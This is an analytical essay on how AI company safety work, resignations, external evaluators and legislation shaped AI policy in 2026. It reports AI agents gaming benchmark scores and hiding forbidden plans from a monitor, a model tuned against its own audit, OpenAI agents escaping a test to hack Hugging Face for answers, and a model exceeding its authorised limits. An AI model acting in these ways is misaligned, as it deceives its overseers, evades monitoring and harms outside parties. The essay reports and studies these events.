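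Wiblin, who favours strong rules, sees several ways for Congress to act despite a hostile president. It could pass measures that already have support in both parties, such as protections against the theft of AI models. It could also attach AI provisions to defence or spending bills, which are hard for a president to veto. Senators could question or block nominees for jobs that involve AI, and committees could make company staff answer questions under oath about what their companies are training and which safety tests they haven't published.

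The hearings are the most likely of these to happen, because the majority can call them without the president's agreement. Senator Ed Markey has already promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will need to "plant new forests" for the paper. Hearings could also help outside groups more than further advertising would, by giving them evidence about the companies that the groups have no power to demand.

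## What safety work inside the companies has changed

Safety staff can change their employer's conduct without a new law, so their influence should be easiest to find in how the companies behave. Some of it can be found there, but it is hard to check because most of the record comes from the companies themselves.

### Training models on people's preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback has affected products more clearly than any of the companies' other safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, published an influential version in 2017 as a way to teach a system goals that nobody can write down precisely.

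People look at pairs of outputs and choose the better one in each pair. Researchers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every output a score. The scores have to predict people's choices by this formula, in which *d* is output A's score minus output B's:

Chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

If two outputs have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. An output that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. The researchers then train the original model to produce outputs with high scores. They also penalise it for writing very differently from before, since it might otherwise find strange outputs that the reward model overrates.

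OpenAI tried this on GPT-3. It reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. OpenAI made the retrained models the default for customers who built on its technology, and trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. Other companies followed. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for its Llama 2-Chat model, according to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

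This is strong evidence that safety researchers changed deployed models, both at their own companies and at rivals, but weaker evidence that they made the world safer. People sometimes prefer an answer that flatters them, so the method can teach a model to tell users what they want to hear. The method also helped turn a program that continued text into a product that millions of people wanted, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the race. A company with no interest in safety would have had good commercial reasons to develop something similar, so the safety researchers may only have made it arrive sooner.

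### AI agents that look for safety fixes

Chen and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Anthropic, studied a newer approach in August 2026. They built "automated alignment researchers", AI agents that invent a training method, test it, check its score and try again. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Each run targeted one of ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) or obeying a disguised harmful request. Four agents first surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose an idea, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small open model on one chip for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard.

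The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

Gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% had closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score 0%, where an ordinary average would give 40%. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

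For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained models in almost all the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for damage. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, not counting the chips, and the people cost $150 an hour. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen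 and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison.

The agents also cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of the 39, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed it. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so a more determined one might have escaped the monitor.

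In another experiment, closer to a commercial product, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had chosen the data by testing it against that same audit, so the 65% is probably too high.

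Chen and colleagues don't claim that Anthropic used any of these methods in a released model, so the study doesn't yet show a change in the company's conduct. It also covers failures that researchers already know how to measure. MIRI fears a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, and a benchmark for today's small models can't test for that.

The study also complicates proposals to ban automated AI research. An AI monitor approved the agents' code, but ControlAI's draft British bill would require a person's approval. The bill might therefore have banned this safety experiment unless Chen and colleagues had replaced the monitor with a person.

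### How a company policy became a legal duty

The influence of companies' internal rules is easier to document than that of their research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first frontier safety framework, and within about two years California law required similar documents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy |
| October 2023 | The British government, about to host the first AI safety summit, asks leading companies to publish their safety policies |
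| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework; days later, 16 companies promise governments at a summit in Seoul to publish such documents |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publish theirs around the deadline agreed in Seoul |
| July–December 2025 | The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all call for published frameworks |

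Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards, and the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind.

Amodei attributes the spread to a Race to the Top, in which rivals copy good practices so as not to lose recruits, but government pressure better explains the publication dates. Companies published in clusters around government summits, and the last group published when a deadline fell due. If recruitment had been the main cause, they would probably have published at scattered times, as each one noticed that it was losing candidates. The order in the table does partly fit Amodei's explanation, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for the same researchers and were the next to publish.

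Anthropic got much of the idea for its Responsible Scaling Policy from outside researchers at METR, then part of a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center. METR published its own explanation of the idea a week after Anthropic released the policy in September 2023. In its guidance that October, the British government asked companies about "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to Anthropic's title.

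So all three explanations are partly right, each for a different stage. METR's researchers helped develop the idea, Anthropic gave officials a working example by adopting it, and governments got the rest of the industry to follow. If Anthropic had refused, METR might have found another company, but probably later.

There is some evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. In May 2025 the company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. It therefore released the model with tighter security and filters that block such requests. This affected a commercial product, though only Anthropic could see all the tests behind the decision.

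### The dropped promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its best-known commitment, a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

This brings Anthropic close to the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leading team takes precautions in proportion to its lead. The promise now protects the public least in a close race, when the pressure to take risks is greatest. If companies copy one another's promises, such exceptions can spread too. OpenAI had already said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

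Anthropic can answer, and MIRI would agree, that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on.

The revision, which came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, also shows a weakness in the laws that grew out of the policy. A company can avoid SB 53's fines for breaking its framework by rewriting the framework first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from court rulings on sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost describes the companies' voluntary commitments as the weakest design of the six, but also as the one that governs the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and he says six cases can't establish causation. Still, the February revision is a good example of what he means by a weak design, because the company could withdraw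 its promise without anyone else's agreement.

### Pauses and a shelved model

The companies stopped some work in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses, and in September OpenAI announced a wider pause and shelved a model.

| Action | Who decided | How long | Cost | Outsiders' evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release (announced 18 August) | OpenAI | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Lost training time; no figure published | OpenAI's own account |
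| Halt to Anthropic's external cyber evaluations, and a pause in its riskier training environments (announced 31 August) | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training pause | Lost training time; no figure published | Anthropic's own account |
| Pause in other work that lets OpenAI's most capable models use tools (late September) | OpenAI | Until it is confident in new safeguards | Potentially large, because training and testing both need tools | OpenAI's own account |
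| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, due for public release in October | OpenAI | No new date given | Sales of a new model | A report in The Wall Street Journal |

These pauses were much shorter than the ones campaigners have asked for, which were at least six months in the 2023 open letter and decades in MIRI's draft agreement. On 3 September, six days after restarting its largest planned run, OpenAI began to release its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. The August pause therefore delayed its products only briefly, if at all.

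It is also hard to say how much credit safety staff deserve. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Any company in that position would have had legal and political reasons to stop and look for the fault, even without a safety team.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. According to press reports, OpenAI found in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. If the reports are accurate, insiders found a danger before the model reached the public, and the company gave up a planned release because of it. No outside group could have done this, because none had the model. But the tests came after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so the same results might not have stopped a release a year earlier.

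Each company made these decisions separately. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a joint pause would be legally risky in the United States. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and an agreement to pause development could look like one. Felstead thinks the possibility of an antitrust case may deter companies even if they would win. He wants Congress or the regulators to clarify which kinds of cooperation on safety are legal, and Anthropic asked a federal agency for similar guidance in 2024. Companies have cooperated on a smaller scale. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for alignment problems in 2025, and the main developers have agreed to share safety information.

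### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, during these events. He wrote that he had changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends in September 2027, so people will be able to check his forecast, unlike MIRI's prediction of extinction.

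Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators in each company, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and cooperation with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they have. He specified that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

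The essay did little to constrain Anthropic, because the steps that would slow its own research depend on other companies or governments. It did draw quick responses. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk agreed with Amodei but said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, the public would see slower progress while companies kept improving their most capable systems internally.

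### Evaluators inside the company

METR's access to Anthropic has grown. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had run only informal pilots with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In October 2026, six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

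That same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

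Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need independence and shouldn't own shares in the firm they assess, but Anthropic still chooses them. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, but Anthropic offered it voluntarily and could withdraw it, as it withdrew its promise to pause.

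On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names the six as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies pledged to strengthen their internal controls and to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

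The essay, the matching pledge and the accord together are the fastest apparent success of the Race to the Top. Altman responded within a day or so, and his pledge repeated Amodei's main condition, employee-like access. The accord is less convincing because "auditors or evaluators" could mean a firm that visits once a year, so the commitment became vaguer as more companies joined. The signatories also had another motive, since a voluntary accord is much less burdensome than the laws Congress was discussing. By mid-October OpenAI had promised embedded evaluators but had not announced any.

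Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*, he had already argued that transparency laws such as SB 53 no longer suffice. He wanted compulsory outside tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. In November he said a law should also require embedded evaluators. If Congress agreed, Anthropic's experiment with METR would give legislators a working example, as Anthropic's scaling policy did for officials in 2023.

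### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR published the most revealing outside evidence about Anthropic on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's researchers worked with internal data and interviews from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said the assessment began before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it.

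METR's estimate of a doubled pace, which Schlangen cited in his article on the American bill, compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. On the index that Anthropic itself uses, the speed-up was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty.

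In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

METR's figures show that Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety, doubled its pace in the year before it asked the industry to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out this contrast. The figures don't show that Amodei broke his word, because most of the period METR measured came before his essay asking for the slowdown, and he had given this same acceleration as a reason for writing it.

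METR also disagreed with Anthropic about its internal rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who went further. After reading Anthropic's report alongside its policy, she thought the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

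This episode is good evidence that outside access matters, because METR published conclusions that were awkward for a company preparing to sell shares. It also shows the limits of that access, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

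That reply is reasonable, but it also supports the critics, because it means that Anthropic has found ways to accelerate AI that its rivals may not have, and that its safety depends partly on keeping them secret. Amodei's defence is still the Race to the Top. thezvi agrees with Amodei that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for its mission, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also doubts one of the signals Amodei relies on, because applicants may praise a safety practice simply to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rival companies about what recruits want.

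METR's figures cover only one company, so they can't show how much Anthropic accelerated the race as a whole or whether OpenAI or Google moved faster because of it. They also measure capabilities, not safety. Chen and colleagues' results with AI agents suggest that AI can speed up safety research too, but the researchers warn that safety research may improve more slowly. Their experiments took half an hour each, while the most serious failures may appear only after an AI system has worked alone for days.

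## Resignations, employee letters and AI incidents in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). The next day, members of Congress from both parties called for action. Politicians cited both his resignation and a July accident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, in support of new rules, but they had started work on many of those rules beforehand.

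### The order of events

The Hugging Face breach began during an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual restrictions for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

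The table lists what followed, with any sign that people had prepared it earlier.

| Date | Event | Sign of earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing frontier models before release | It appeared the same day as OpenAI's announcement |
| 23 July | Representatives Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | The posted draft carries the date 13 July |
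| 23 July | Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduce the Frontier Act | It grew out of their June draft |
| 28 July | More than 1,000 AI company employees publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None known |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence | Sanders proposed a data-centre moratorium in March and held a panel on extinction in April |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns; Alex Sobel introduces the British bill to ban superintelligence | ControlAI had already drafted and published the British bill |
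| 9 September | Two senators write to OpenAI about the breach; other members of Congress propose a new regulator and a special session | House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI the week before |
| 11 September | More than 70 British parliamentarians back Sobel's bill | Most of ControlAI's supporters at Westminster had signed up by May |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Altman, Hassabis and Musk agree | Amodei had signed the July letter |

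### Bills that were older than the breach

The AI Kill Switch Act appears to have been drafted before the breach became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) gives the draft's date as three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI's announcement and cited the incident, and Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reported concerns that it was a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident".

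The bill's wording supports the earlier date. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not apply to it. If the sponsors had written the bill because of the breach, they would probably have made sure it applied.

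An episode in June is a likelier source. The Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after learning that Amazon researchers had got round the safeguards on one of them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the department relented later that month. Rep. Ted Lieu's office complains in its press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law". A direct power to order a shutdown would solve that problem. The dates fit, though nobody has published a record of when Lieu's staff began drafting.

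In June, Moran had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, according to a Politico article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). On 17 July, before anyone had publicly connected OpenAI with the breach, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator for frontier models.

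Sanders had committed himself earlier still. His April panel included Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and by 4 May the critics Bender and Hanna (2026) were discussing his "descent into doomerism" in a podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. The breach gave him new material, and his September announcement quotes messages that OpenAI's agents sent each other, but he already believed that AI threatened humanity. He made the announcement five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation could not have prompted it.

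The breach had a clearer effect on inquiries. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the attack, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, also asked OpenAI for information. Campaigners and an insider may also have contributed, since watchdog organisations had asked Congress for an investigation on 31 July and Hawley's letter went out the day after Coxon resigned.

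Another bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have a federal agency write guidelines for controlling AI agents. Common Dreams reported that its sponsors introduced it on 3 September, but WLRN dates their announcement to 9 September. If the earlier date is right, Coxon had no influence on the bill. Whichever date is right, the sponsors cited Hugging Face.

### The employees' letter and the company chiefs

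The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said society might need the option to buy time for security and oversight, and warned that competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone. More than 1,100 people eventually signed.

According to the Greek news site Insider, the signatories included Amodei, his co-founder Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee risks little by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, so the letter is weak evidence of a revolt inside the companies, but better evidence that senior people at rival companies had agreed on a position before September.

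This affects how much credit Coxon should get for the company chiefs' statements. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days after Coxon left, but the proposal had already been public for six weeks, the title closely follows that of the July letter, and the reasons Amodei gave had arisen before the resignation. The resignation may have led Amodei to publish sooner, or made it awkward for Altman and Musk to disagree.

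The chiefs' agreement didn't persuade House Speaker Mike Johnson or President Trump. Johnson said on 13 September that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, and Trump asked the next day when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. The House had one week of work left before its election break.

### Why Congress listened to Coxon

Much of Coxon's warning would have been familiar to readers of MIRI's work. He wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to a summary of his Wall Street Journal interview by Reporter, another Greek site, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed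 down together.

The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) attributes the resigning researcher's success to a colleague. Within hours, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His statements were much harder to dismiss than a campaigner's opinion because he was criticising his own employer's readiness in the field he was responsible for.

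Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned earlier, in February, warning that the "world is in peril", according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. No comparable rush of proposals followed, so leaving Anthropic with a warning wasn't enough by itself to prompt one. Between February and September, AI models broke into real companies and legislators wrote bills they wanted to pass. Sharma's warning was also vaguer than Coxon's, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

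Politicians connected the resignation with the incidents. Trahan complained that safety researchers were resigning while powerful models were "breaking out of their labs". Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing his kill switch bill. Coxon wrote in the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates into Turkish, that the breach had helped the prospects of a slowdown by making agreements on pace between American companies more feasible.

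Public opinion also helped, because Coxon was speaking to people who already had reasons to distrust the companies. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) argues that Americans had already turned against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and that people outside the industry reacted to a 10% risk as they would to an aircraft safety alarm.

The News International also credits the resignation with uniting senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind one safety bill. But Thune and Klobuchar had introduced the first version together in November 2023. Cruz's interest was newer, and surprising because he had championed a ban on state AI laws. He called Coxon's thread "highly concerning" on television. This is reasonable evidence that the thread affected what he was willing to say, though not necessarily what was in the bill.

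### What the 2024 departures changed

Employees had left OpenAI with public warnings in 2024. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led its team for aligning superintelligence, resigned that May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The News International says Congress ignored them. That is mostly right about legislation, but a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that September where William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified about safety.

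The clearest result was at OpenAI, where departing staff became freer to criticise the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that they risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to disparage OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms within days of the report and released most former employees from them. Anthropic said that summer that it would not enforce similar clauses in some of its severance agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

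In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to protect staff who warn about risks. Legislators took up the idea, and California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, went to a House committee in May 2025 and had made no progress by late November 2026.

The departures did much less to slow AI development. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, to build superintelligence. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, adding a team usually makes a disaster more likely, so a resignation in protest can increase the risk if it leads to a new company.

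But the 2024 departures may have made Coxon's easier. He had worked at OpenAI for most of the previous three years and criticised it freely. Under the old exit terms, that criticism could have lost him any shares he had earned there.

### Leaving compared with staying

Leaving still costs employees money. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only about two months, and employees of young companies normally have to stay a year before they own any of their shares. He therefore probably gave up all his shares shortly before the company planned to go public. This made him more believable, because he had nothing obvious to gain.

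He also lost access. A former employee can't see the next model or object to its release, and what he knows soon becomes outdated. Confidentiality rules still stop former staff from revealing technical secrets. Coxon's thread was mainly about what his colleagues believe, so politicians learned from it that experts were frightened but got little new evidence about the systems. By contrast, when METR's reviewers assessed Anthropic in the autumn, they could publish a measurement of how fast its research was accelerating.

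A former insider can also lose trust if people come to see him as a campaigner. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Coxon said the decision to resign was his own. If he had coordinated with the nonprofits, his resignation would be partly their work, but no evidence of this has appeared.

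Hubinger, who has stayed at Anthropic, said the company was trying its best but wasn't on track to solve the problem. According to Common Dreams, Samuel Marks, who leads research there on supervising advanced models, said developers who fear extinction continue because of commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible companies would otherwise get ahead. Marks also thinks worry tends to increase with seniority. If so, the people with the most power over these companies are already worried, and making them more worried may not change what they do.

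Coxon asked researchers who remain to use the moment to demand different conditions. They have considerable bargaining power if they act together. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated. He was back within days. No comparable group has threatened to leave over safety. The July letter had more signatories, but they addressed their request to the government.

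Resigning and staying can also support each other. Coxon drew attention that a current employee might not have got, and Hubinger and Marks, who were still employees, confirmed his account. But each resignation leaves fewer people inside who can confirm what the next person to resign says. The economist Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) how those who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most determined critics.

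### Incidents, insiders or advocates

Most of the important proposals date from before 16 July, so the breach was probably not the main cause of the political activity. It does explain the Senate inquiries and probably the Stop Rogue AI Act, and it gave sponsors of older bills a vivid example. Lieu said on 6 August that further hacks by AI agents made his bill more urgent.

The best evidence for insiders' influence is the response in Congress on 9 September. Besides the two senators' letters, Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal AI regulator, Representative Anna Paulina Luna proposed a special session of Congress, and Senator Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. No day in the seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement had brought a comparable response. But members of Congress are usually away in August, and 9 September was the Wednesday after Labor Day, when they normally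 return, so some of these proposals would probably have appeared that week anyway. They were also quick to make, since proposing a special session doesn't require a finished bill.

The idea that advocates had proposals ready fits Britain best. ControlAI had drafted Sobel's bill before Coxon's resignation and the parliamentarians' letter. Miotti presents the letter as a response to Coxon's warning, but Sobel introduced the bill on the day Coxon resigned, and ControlAI would have wanted parliamentarians' signatures anyway.

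Many proposals were also ready in Washington, but legislators' own offices seem to have prepared most of them. ControlAI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and a specialist from the Future of Life Institute endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act on the day it was introduced. They had presumably seen it in advance, though an endorsement doesn't show that they helped write it. ControlAI's own draft ban was already circulating.

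Companies had prepared for the same opportunity. On 9 September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "policy window is open, for now" and that the company intended to use it. OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules based on requirements it said it already met, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Sanders invited three outside researchers to his private briefing for senators, but no speakers from the AI companies. Company executives had attended the Senate's AI forums in 2023.

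Events and insiders mostly drew more attention to proposals that already existed, judging by the dates. They may also have had effects that a timeline can't show. For example, Lieu and Moran might not have finished their July draft without the breach. Khanna, however, might have called for a regulator that week even if Coxon had kept his job.

Congress publishes the date on which each member co-sponsors a bill, and those dates would be a better test of Coxon's influence. If many more members signed on to the AI Kill Switch Act in the two weeks after 8 September than in the two weeks after the breach became public, that would be evidence of influence, after allowing for the summer break. The bill was still in committee on 26 November. By then, House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus, which gives him a say over what the House takes up in January.

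## What earlier movements and studies of lobbying show

Most attempts to change American federal policy fail for years, so a stalled bill is weak evidence that its supporters campaigned badly. Political scientists have measured how often lobbying works, and historians have studied earlier movements that, like MIRI, tried to stop governments from building or using a dangerous technology, including the campaigns against nuclear weapons and landmines.

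### How often lobbying changes policy

The best base rates come from *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They wanted a random sample of what lobbyists work on, because famous scandals and laws give a misleading picture. They drew organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, with the busiest organisations most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates Medicaid pays social workers in nursing facilities, and they followed each for four years. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002.

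| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues (69%) | 58 issues (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 issues (13%) | 13 issues (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 issues (17%) | 27 issues (28%) |

Policy rarely changed, but when it did, the change was usually large. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the first two-year period and continued after it. MIRI turned to policy in January 2024 and had not won a ban by December 2026, which is what one would expect of almost any campaign given these figures. But few of the 98 issues involved a demand as large as a worldwide halt, so 28% probably greatly overestimates MIRI's chances over four years.

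Baumgartner and colleagues found that money made little difference to who won. They counted everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side, whether or not they worked together. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47%. Neither figure differs significantly from 50%.

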